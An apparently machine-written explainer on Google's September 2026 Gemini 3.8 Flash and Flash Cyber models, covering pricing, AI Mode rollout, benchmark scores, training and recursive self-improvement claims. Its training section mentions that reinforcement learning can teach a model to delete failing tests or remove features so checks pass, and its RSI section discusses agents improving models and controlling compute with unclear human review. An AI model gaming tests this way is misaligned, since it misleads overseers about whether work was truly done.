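# Google's September 2026 release of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

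## What did Google release on 2 September 2026?

Gemini is Google's family of AI models, developed mainly at its research laboratory, Google DeepMind. On 2 September 2026, Google added two models to the family. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model that writes computer programs, reads documents and carries out long office tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber specializes in computer security. It finds vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and writes code changes, called patches, to remove them.

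Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster, cheaper models, Pro for its large flagship models, and Flash-Lite for a line still lighter than Flash. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* places Flash between the "deep-reasoning" Pro models and the Flash-Lite models, which are meant for high-volume use. People outside Google don't know how much smaller Flash is than Pro, because the company has not disclosed the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), according to *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently.

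In its launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google says that both models share "the same foundational intelligence". It credits part of the gains in coding and reasoning to training in cybersecurity, so the general model also benefited from the security work. Google has given few details of how it specialised 3.8 Flash Cyber. It said slightly more about the previous version, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Google made that model by fine-tuning 3.5 Flash, which means training the finished model further on a narrow field.

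The two models differ most clearly in their safeguards. Google ships 3.8 Flash with safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It loosened the restrictions on security work in Flash Cyber, because defenders need to do things that the safeguards on 3.8 Flash may block. Attackers could use the same abilities, so Google put 3.8 Flash on general release but offers Flash Cyber only to organisations that it has vetted through the new Fairwind Program. The program admits governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software, so headlines such as TNW's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) describe it too narrowly.

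### What the general model takes in and puts out

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. "Cat" would normally be one token, while "vulnerability" might take two or three. Google bills developers by the token. Until the end of 2026, 3.8 Flash has an introductory price of $0.75 per million tokens it reads and $3.75 per million it writes.

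Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video and replies in text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card that sets out its uses, limits and safety results. The model's context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is 1 million tokens, and a single reply can run to 64,000. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the exact limits as 1,048,576 and 65,536. Artificial Analysis puts a million tokens at about 1,500 A4 pages, which would make the longest possible reply a little under a hundred pages. A single request can include about 8.4 hours of audio, or about 45 minutes of video with sound and an hour without.

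The model cannot produce pictures or sound, according to Google's specification page for programmers, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. It can search the web, run code and, in a preview version, operate a computer. Google sells separate models for speech, some of which are also numbered 3.8. It released Gemini 3.8 Live, for spoken conversation, on 15 September and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which reads text aloud, a week later.

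A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training material ends. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 for 3.8 Flash, but says the model's knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, the cutoff of the wider Gemini 3 series and about twenty months before the launch. The model card doesn't list those domains, so users can't easily tell which date applies to a given question. For example, the model may know a law passed in the summer of 2025 well or not at all, so a web search is safer.

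Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for the model Google had released three weeks earlier, lists the same inputs, token limits and split cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, also has the same context window and maximum reply. Google's claims for 3.8 Flash are about how well it works within those limits.

### Three releases or four

The September launch was the latest in a quick run, which Google records in its dated log of changes for developers.

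| Model | Release date (2026) | Days since the previous Flash model | Launched or announced with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 | 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 23 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 | 3.8 Flash Cyber |

In its announcement, Google counts three Flash releases in six weeks. Shao (2026) counts four in the Fortune article *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Both counts are right, but they start from different releases. Google starts with 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 43 days before the launch of 3.8 Flash. Shao starts with 3.5 Flash on 19 May, and the three gaps in the table add up to 106 days. Both counts leave out Flash-Lite, the Cyber variants and the Flash models that make video or speech.

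Google's pace looks different depending on where the count starts. The six-week count covers only its fastest stretch, while the longer one also covers the two slow months before that, including June, when Google had expected to ship a new Pro model that it still had not released in September. The pace had picked up by either count, since the previous general Flash model, Gemini 3 Flash, went into preview on 17 December 2025, five months before 3.5 Flash.

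These were also small steps in the continuous revision of one line of models. Google DeepMind based 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, and 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash. The model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists 3.5 Flash as that model's base.

When Google launched 3.8 Flash, it told developers that 3.7 Flash "remains fully supported" for work where computing cost matters most. Five weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated 3.7 Flash and began automatically sending all requests for it to 3.8 Flash. On 13 October it released Gemini 4 Argon, which it calls its most capable model. Any ranking of 3.8 Flash from September 2026 therefore compares it only with models available that month.

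### Agents, harnesses and effort levels

Google markets 3.8 Flash mainly for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a terminal or a web browser. If a programmer asks why a program crashes, an ordinary chatbot makes an educated guess, while an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again until the crash is gone. Gemini Spark, a paid assistant that Google moved to 3.7 Flash in August, is an agent for office work. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, it consolidates files, drafts emails and updates status documents for the user.

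A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies the tools, runs the steps and checks the output. Changes to the harness can make an agent quicker or more reliable even if the model stays the same. In the May 2026 version of Google's Antigravity Agent, for example, the file-editing tool rewrote the whole file even to change one line. In the 17 September version, the tool replaces only the lines that need changing, and Google added tools for searching through files, which agents had previously done with typed commands.

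Flash Cyber's harness is CodeMender, which Google DeepMind built to find vulnerabilities, judge their severity and patch them. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes it as a collection of prompts, code files and other technical assets. In July, Google said that CodeMender ran several 3.5 Flash Cyber agents together and combined their work into a single report.

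The effort level, which Google's developer documentation calls the thinking level, controls how much 3.8 Flash reasons before it answers. It can be set to low, medium or high. Google Cloud recommends low for simple jobs, such as a quick search through a transcript, and high for multi-step reasoning across a video of an hour or more. More reasoning uses more tokens, so answers take longer and cost more.

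In launch-day measurements from Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model scored 59 points on the firm's main index at high effort, 57 at medium and 52 at low. Lowering the effort from high to low cut the average time per task from 2.5 minutes to 0.8 and the average token cost per benchmark task from $0.58 to $0.24. At high effort the model wrote about 48,000 tokens per task, or some 70 pages of text by the page estimate above.

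The default effort level is medium, at which the model scored 57. Artificial Analysis' headline score of 59 is for high effort.

### How to read the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different models. DeepSWE v1.1, for instance, tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing code. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort passed about 74% of the scored runs.

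A benchmark score depends on the whole set-up, including the harness and effort level. In August, Google DeepMind gave 3.7 Flash a score of 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work at a command line, but Google Cloud's guide to 3.8 Flash lists 3.7 Flash at 81.6%. A different harness, a different effort level or different runs could each produce a gap of that size. The gap is larger than many of those between rival models in launch-day tables, so comparisons are safest between scores from one tester under the same conditions.

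Many scores are labelled pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on methods for an earlier Gemini model, specifies that the model may not make several attempts in parallel or take a majority vote among its own answers. This restriction matters because extra attempts raise scores quickly. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. On CWE-Bench, a patching test run by the company Collinear, Flash Cyber fixed 47.2% of the flaws on its first attempt.

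The 59 points above come from the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. These cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 points more than 3.7 Flash, and Artificial Analysis attributes the rise mainly to agentic tests. On 𝜏³-Banking, a test of tool use, the model gained 12 points.

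Artificial Analysis also changes how it calculates the index from time to time. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, replaced three of the component tests with newer versions, dropped another and gave more weight to work by agents. A minor update to version 4.1.1 on 6 August raised scores slightly because the firm had improved its automatic graders. After that update, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 four weeks later.

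Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations, and the scores have shifted much further. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 57 at launch and now scores 30. The score fell because the evaluations changed, so comparing the 30 with another model's score from September would be badly misleading.

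## Where can people use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and what does it cost?

Google released 3.8 Flash to consumers, programmers and companies on launch day, but on different terms. Consumers need a paid subscription to Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, which lets them use the model in the Gemini app (Google's chatbot), Google Sheets (its spreadsheet program) and AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers queries with AI-written text.

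Programmers can use Gemini 3.8 Flash through the Gemini API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive replies. They can try it in Google AI Studio, a website for testing prompts, or use it in Antigravity, Google's environment for coding with agents. It is also the default model for Google's ready-made Antigravity Agent.

Companies can get the model through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Google Cloud lists the model as generally available, which means customers can use it in live products as well as trials. They can also keep processing within the United States or the European Union.

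Programmers can use 3.8 Flash through the API's free tier, which has lower usage limits and no charge for input or output tokens. Consumers have to pay to use the model in the Gemini app. Google uses what people send through the free tier to improve its products, which it does not do with paid traffic. That makes the free tier fine for trying the model out but poorly suited to confidential material such as a client's contracts.

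### How AI Mode produces an answer

AI Mode has by far the largest potential audience of these products. It passed one billion monthly users within a year of its debut, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search* from May 2026. It is less clear how much those people use it. PPC Land's *AI Mode* compares Google's figure with data from the firm Datos, which found that AI Mode accounted for less than 0.2% of US desktop search events in early 2026. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things.

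AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search, where a user types a question, gets a written answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions in the same session. It differs from AI Overviews, the short summaries that Google places above some ordinary search results.

The model first turns the question into several related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, when someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model searches separately for weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nick Fox, who oversees Search at Google, has said that one request can involve tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches.

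Google's ranking systems then fetch relevant pages from its index, and the model writes one answer from them. This process, called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use pages newer than its training material. Outsiders disagree about how good the retrieved pages are. In 2025, experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch, a retrieval system that is faster but less accurate than full Google Search. Google has not confirmed this.

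When a subscriber selects 3.8 Flash in AI Mode, that model writes the searches and the answer, but the search index stays the same. A stronger model may split up a hard question more sensibly and make fewer mistakes when combining information from the pages, but it still depends on what the searches return. The scores Google highlighted at launch came largely from coding, finance and legal work, so they are weak evidence that AI Mode's answers improved.

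### Who got which model in AI Mode

When Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived in AI Mode on 2 September 2026, subscribers could pick it from a menu behind a plus sign, where it was listed between "Auto" and "Pro". Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* reported the same day that non-paying users had no menu to change models and stayed on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the worldwide default since 19 May. Robby Stein, who runs product development for Search, did not say which model "Auto" used.

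Non-paying users were probably getting Gemini 3.5 Flash, but this is not certain. In August, several practitioners who tested the menu, including the search consultant Glenn Gabe, described the default as the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and PPC Land notes that Google's documentation does not name a default.

The languages covered by the rollout are also unclear. Stein announced it for subscribers "around the world" without naming any languages, while Schwartz's *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out in Google Search* described it as English only at first, like the rollout of 3.7 Flash.

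Google runs AI Mode on Flash models because they are faster and cost less, according to Search Engine Journal, and both matter a great deal at the scale of Search. One question can set off dozens of searches, and the model has to read the results while the user waits.

Schwartz expected Google to offer 3.8 Flash to everyone within weeks or months. Google instead moved on to its next generation of models.

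| Date (2026) | Model added to AI Mode | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Everyone, as the default |
| 14 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pro and Ultra subscribers, in English |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Subscribers |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, as the default |
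| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon | Pro and Ultra subscribers |

*Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) is the source for the October entry, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) is the source for the Carbon entry. The change that reached non-paying users came on 12 November, when Google made Hydrogen the default for all users and began using it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

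There is no sign that 3.8 Flash was ever the default. Non-paying users seem to have gone straight from the 3.5 models to Hydrogen, ten weeks after subscribers got 3.8 Flash. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports that Google called Hydrogen the biggest model upgrade to Search so far and said it brought better query fan-out and a broader range of links. Subscribers can now also choose Neon, which appears next to Hydrogen in the menu shown in Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (2026).

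These swaps make AI Mode harder to study, for example for a publisher checking how often it links to their site. Tests from late August and early September may have used different models, so a change in the links may have nothing to do with the site. Search Engine Journal advises recording the model's name with every test.

### Token prices before and after 31 December 2026

Google will double the introductory price of 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027.

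| US dollars per million tokens | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Output | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| Cached input | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Batch or flex input | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Batch or flex output | 1.875 | 3.75 |
| Priority input | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| Priority output | 6.75 | 13.50 |

Google counts the model's reasoning as output and bills it at the same rate as the answer. A one-line reply can therefore cost far more than one line of output if the model first reasons for several pages.

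Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier request. Google can reuse that work, so it charges a tenth of the normal input price. It also charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour to keep text in the cache, and this price doubles in January too.

Batch and flex requests, which are for work that can wait, cost half as much as standard ones, and priority requests cost 80% more. From January, the batch price will equal today's standard price, so a company that processes documents overnight could avoid the increase by switching from standard to batch requests.

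Web searches cost extra. A paying developer gets 5,000 free searches a month, shared across Gemini 3 and newer models, and then pays $14 per thousand. One request can trigger several searches, and Google charges for each. An agent that makes 20 searches beyond the free allowance adds $0.28 to the bill.

Google is ending the introductory price of 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash on the same day, so moving back to an older Flash model won't avoid the increase.

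### Why the same token price meant a larger bill

Google launched 3.8 Flash at the same price per token as 3.7 Flash, but the new model uses more tokens for the same job. At launch, Google described the change as "3.8 Flash works harder," a phrase that Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* attributes to Tulsee Doshi, a senior director of product management at Google, and Raluca Ada Popa, who leads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind.

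On complex tasks, the model takes extra reasoning steps, calls its tools repeatedly and, according to Google's developer guide, checks its work as it goes. For example, a programmer who asks it to fix a bug might find that it also reran the tests after every small change. This can catch mistakes, but the customer pays for all the extra work. Google warned developers that the model uses more tokens, especially at higher effort levels.

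Artificial Analysis found that, at high effort, 3.8 Flash cost $0.58 per task on its Intelligence Index, compared with $0.40 for 3.7 Flash. The firm puts the increase at about 40%, though the rounded figures give 45%. 3.8 Flash wrote 30% more output tokens per task and took more turns (rounds of calling tools and reading the results) in the tests of agents.

| Model and effort level | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
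|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | $0.26 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | $0.40 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | $0.24 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | $0.41 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | $0.58 | 2.5 |

The increase was steeper at medium effort, the default setting, where 3.8 Flash cost 58% more than 3.7 Flash. The 3.7 Flash figure at medium effort comes from Artificial Analysis's August tests.

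A developer who had used 3.7 Flash at high effort could avoid most of the cost increase by switching to medium effort on 3.8 Flash, which cost one cent more per task and scored one point higher on the index. Staying at high effort cost noticeably more but brought a larger improvement.

Developers who stayed on 3.7 Flash to save tokens could do so only until 8 October, when Google began sending their requests to 3.8 Flash. If their effort settings carried over, they began paying more per task without changing their software.

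The new model was also a little slower, at about 300 tokens per second against the 340 that Artificial Analysis measured for 3.7 Flash in August. How much slower it was per task is unclear, because Artificial Analysis reported 3.7 Flash's time at high effort as 1.7 minutes in August and 2.2 minutes in September. The September figure is safer to compare with 3.8 Flash's 2.5 minutes, because the firm published the two together.

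### Where the 58 cents go

At high effort, 3.8 Flash writes about 48,000 tokens per task, which cost $0.18 at $3.75 per million. The remaining $0.40 per task must be mostly for input, even though input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens.

Input costs so much because the model keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the harness sends it the whole record of the agent's work, including the instructions, opened files, commands and their results, and this record grows with every step.

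Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more. Over 30 steps, the model reads about 1.2 million tokens, of which only 68,000 are new. If Google charges the cached rate for everything the model has read before, the input costs about $0.13, compared with $0.88 without caching.

If the same agent takes 60 steps, it reads about 4.1 million tokens, and the input costs about $0.40 even with perfect caching. Doubling the steps has tripled the input cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that checks its work more often can cost much more without writing much more.

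In the measured tasks, 3.8 Flash wrote about 11,000 more tokens per task than 3.7 Flash, a 30% increase to 48,000. Those extra tokens cost only $0.04, so most of the rise from $0.40 to $0.58 must have come from the extra reading. Developers will therefore save little on long tasks by asking for shorter answers. They can save more by limiting the number of steps, keeping large files out of the record and making sure that caching works.

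### What the January increase does to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

If 3.8 Flash keeps using the same number of tokens per task, its cost per task will double when token prices do, to about $1.16 at high effort. This figure is calculated from the September averages, not measured by Artificial Analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI flagship model, had much higher token prices than Flash. OpenAI announced it at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, as quoted by Willison (2026). Flash's introductory output price was an eighth of Sol's, but the gap in cost per task was much smaller.

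In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $1.04 per task for Sol at maximum effort. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, which uses the firm's index to compare Sol's effort levels, reports $0.95 by late August. Both figures are below $1.16, and Sol at maximum effort scored higher than 3.8 Flash.

For a fairer comparison, the table pairs settings at which the two models scored about the same. Their scores are equal in the first two rows, and Sol scored one point lower in the last. Sol has more effort levels than Flash, including xhigh, which is just below the maximum.

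| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cost per task until 31 December | Calculated cost from January | Comparable GPT-5.6 Sol setting | Sol's cost per task, late August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $0.58 | $1.16 | Xhigh | $0.63 |
| Medium | $0.41 | $0.82 | High | $0.43 |
| Low | $0.24 | $0.48 | Low | $0.18 |

At the introductory price, 3.8 Flash was 8% cheaper than Sol at the top setting and 5% cheaper at the middle one, but a third more expensive at the lowest. From January it would cost nearly twice as much as Sol at the top and middle settings and more than twice as much at the lowest. Google's claim of near-frontier performance at low cost therefore depends heavily on a discount that ends after four months.

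Sol may now be even cheaper, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a reduced price of $4 and $20 per million tokens, and Dubach's figures may not include that cut. The cost per task also depends on the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses a later version of the index, puts Sol at low effort at $0.26 per task, up from $0.18 in August. The $1.16 for Flash is therefore comparable only with the August and September figures. Costs for a company's own tasks may differ even more, particularly if those tasks need only a few steps.

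Developers choosing a model in January will also have newer options. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026) lists Hydrogen at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, the same prices Google will charge for 3.8 Flash by then.

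## How was Gemini 3.8 Flash trained, and did AI agents help to improve it?

Google trained Gemini 3.8 Flash starting from 3.7 Flash, which it had released 20 days earlier, rather than from scratch. It attributes the gains over 3.7 Flash to cybersecurity training and to long loops in which AI agents tested and refined the models. Both could well have helped, but Google has published no measurements that show how much.

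### Six models in a row

| Model | Card published | Built from | What the card adds about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No earlier model | Architecture, kinds of data, hardware, software |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Hardware, software |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A later knowledge cutoff |
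| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Unspecified "algorithmic improvements" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Nothing |

The only real description of 3.8 Flash's architecture and training data is five model cards back, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The 3.8 card refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the 3.6 card, and so on through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025).

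Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many sections called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. If a model had 64 experts and used 4 per token, it could store much more than a model with only 4 experts, for roughly the same computing cost per token. (These numbers are only an illustration, because Google has not given the real ones.)

The Flash models presumably share this design, but Google does not explain in any of the cards how it got from a large Pro model to a smaller Flash one. It may have used distillation, a common technique in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one.

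Google first trained Gemini 3 Pro on web pages, code, images, audio and video. It then trained the model on instructions, human judgements of which answers were better, and multi-step reasoning problems, including mathematical proofs. The training data came from public datasets, web crawling, licensing deals, Google's users and staff, and other AI models.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, says that the user data include people's chats with the Gemini apps and that Gemini 3 models generated some of the training material. Google last updated the summary on 2 July, before releasing 3.6 Flash, so the newest model it names is 3.5 Flash.

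Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, while Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 for 3.6 Flash. Google must have added newer training data in between, but the 3.6 Flash model card still refers readers to the old description of the data. The 3.8 Flash model card doesn't mention cybersecurity training or agent loops. The claims about both come from Google's launch announcement.

### What further training can change in three weeks

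Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text and other material. This takes a lot of time and computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers work on how the model uses that knowledge, for example how it follows instructions or plans a long task.

Post-training can be quick. The Google DeepMind researcher Yi Tay said on the podcast Latent Space that the team took about a week to train the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

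Google may also have had more than three weeks to develop 3.8 Flash. It launched 20 days after 3.7, but work on it could have begun before 3.7 came out. Flash models need less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several teams can try different changes at once, according to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Shao summarises.

Google probably relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train Gemini 3.8 Flash. In this method, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Google DeepMind lists the method for Gemini 3 Pro but has given no details for 3.8 Flash. It works especially well when a computer can check the answer.

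Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the model makes eight attempts. The computer runs the program's tests after each one. Two attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the passing attempts +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

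Nobody has to write out a correct solution, so developers can repeat this over a huge number of tasks. The tasks need to be the right difficulty, because if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

A model trained this way can pick up useful habits, such as reading error messages closely or rerunning the tests after a change. This would fit Google's remark that 3.8 Flash "works harder". But because the training rewards anything that passes the check, a model can also pick up bad habits, such as deleting a failing test if that lets it pass.

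Reinforcement learning is less suited to teaching new facts, and 3.8 Flash's scores roughly fit that. In Google Cloud's comparison, the model scored 9.2 points higher than 3.7 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test, but 0.3 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

The gains were uneven even within coding. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of programming agents, rose by only 1.2 points. The Terminal-Bench gain would also shrink to 5 points if measured against Google DeepMind's higher August score for 3.7 Flash. Some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens that 3.8 Flash uses on each task.

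### Can security training make a model better at coding?

Google attributes the coding and reasoning gains to "a number of innovations", including "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". It does not name the others or say how much each one contributed.

The idea is plausible, because security work uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. For example, a program that opens image files reads the width and height from the file and sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size. If an attacker makes a file with a small listed size but a lot of data, the program may write past the end of that memory, which can let the attacker take over the computer.

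Finding and fixing the flaw is much like what a programmer does when hunting for an ordinary bug. A model has to read code it has never seen, follow the width and height through several files and notice that nothing compares them with the amount of data. It then has to make a file that crashes the program. To fix the flaw, it has to add a check in the right place without blocking normal pictures.

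Security tasks also suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check that the file crashes the old program but not the patched one, and that the patched program still passes its usual tests. Without the last check, a model could "fix" the flaw by removing the ability to open images.

However, a model may learn to spot common security flaws without getting much better at building software. CyberGym, the standard test for finding vulnerabilities, covers only programs in C and C++, two languages in which memory errors are common. If Google's training tasks were similar, what the model learned might not help much with a website written in JavaScript. Google has not said which tasks or languages it used. It also reported gains in financial and legal work, which are harder to explain by security training.

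If security training was a major cause of the gains, one might expect cybersecurity performance to improve first. But in its safety assessment, Google DeepMind found no material increase in performance over 3.7 Flash in the domains of its Frontier Safety Framework, which include cybersecurity. The framework is the company's set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Both statements can be true. The framework covers help for attackers, while Google says it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them. Google may also have done much of the security training before it released 3.7 Flash, in which case comparing the two models would not show it.

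Google could test its claim by training two copies of 3.7 Flash with the same amount of computing power, one on security tasks and the other on ordinary programming tasks. The second copy needs training too, because almost any extra practice with code might help. Google would then give both copies coding problems unrelated to security, with the same token limit, and repeat the experiment a few times to rule out luck. If the copy trained on security did better, that would be good evidence for the claim.

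Google's announcement and model card don't include such a comparison, so its explanation is, for now, a reasonable hypothesis. Google knows the training process, but it also has a commercial interest in the explanation because it sells a security product.

### What the agent loops may have done

Google also claims that long-running agent loops "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". It does not say which model powered the agents, what they could change or how long they ran.

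In one possible loop, an agent would first read through tasks that the model had failed. It might find that the model often stops when a command takes too long. The agent could then write practice tasks with slow commands, start a short training run and test the result. If the scores went up, the change would stay, and the agent would look for the next weakness.

Google had agents that could work for that long. Two days before the launch, Google (2026) described Teamwork, a system in which groups of agents criticise and revise each other's work for hours or days. Groups using 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems, mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, for which a computer checked the proof. The agents improved their proofs without changing 3.7 Flash itself.

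Google had used similar language for more modest work. In May, Google's *Gemini 3.5* described a "self-improvement loop" in which one agent built a game and another played it. In August, Google showed three agents helping to train a robotics model. Shao points out that the September claim goes further, because this time the loops refined the Gemini models themselves.

An agent in such a loop that keeps every change that raises a score may end up fitting the model to the tests. Scores from outside testers help check for this. The rise on the Intelligence Index suggests that the improvement was real, but doesn't indicate whether agents or human researchers produced it.

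### Was this recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means using AI systems to improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Many AI researchers see it as a long-term goal, but many safety experts fear it because each model might build a better successor faster than people could supervise the process.

On launch day, Google DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao wrote on X that 3.8 Flash was "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI". Whether that is fair depends largely on what counts as RSI, or recursive self-improvement. The essay *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself* distinguishes a model that retries its own work, a system that helps people do AI research, and a system that truly improves itself.

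| What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects its own work and tries again | Design and train the model | The game-building agents in May |
| Tests a model, tunes it or runs experiments on it | Set the goals, choose the tests and decide which changes to keep | The likeliest reading of Google's September claim |
| Designs and trains its successor unaided | Nothing essential | None announced by Google |

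People probably still directed the work on 3.8 Flash. According to Shao, AI companies that use one generation of models to help build the next usually keep a good deal of human oversight. In its August safety tests, Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could complete single coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. This evidence would be weaker if the loops ran on a more capable model that Google had not released.

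The scores do not show a sudden acceleration either. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, 3.7 Flash scored 56 and 3.8 Flash scored 59. The gains were 4 points in 23 days and then 3 points in 20 days, or roughly a point a week both times. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, and points may be harder to gain near the top of the index than lower down.

Other factors may also have sped up the releases, including the coding team that Google formed in the spring. To isolate the agents' effect, Google would have to publish data such as how many of the changes in 3.8 Flash were proposed by agents and how much time the agents saved researchers.

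In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said on Google's podcast that agents now control part of the company's computing budget and run experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also described full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as still far away. Google has not said how much computing power the agents control or how often people review their work.

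A few days later, Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view, calling RSI a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are consistent if he was using the term more loosely the second time. According to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, AI systems help researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

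These remarks came almost three months after the release of 3.8 Flash and mostly concern Gemini 4, so the agents that worked on 3.8 Flash may have had less freedom. If Google still considered full RSI far away in November, it had almost certainly not achieved it in September.

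## Did Gemini 3.8 Flash close Google's gap in coding?

Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly closed the gap on DeepSWE v1.1, the first test in Google's launch table, scoring within half a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about a fifth of the cost. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder test, Opus 5 scored nearly three times as high.

### How far behind Google was

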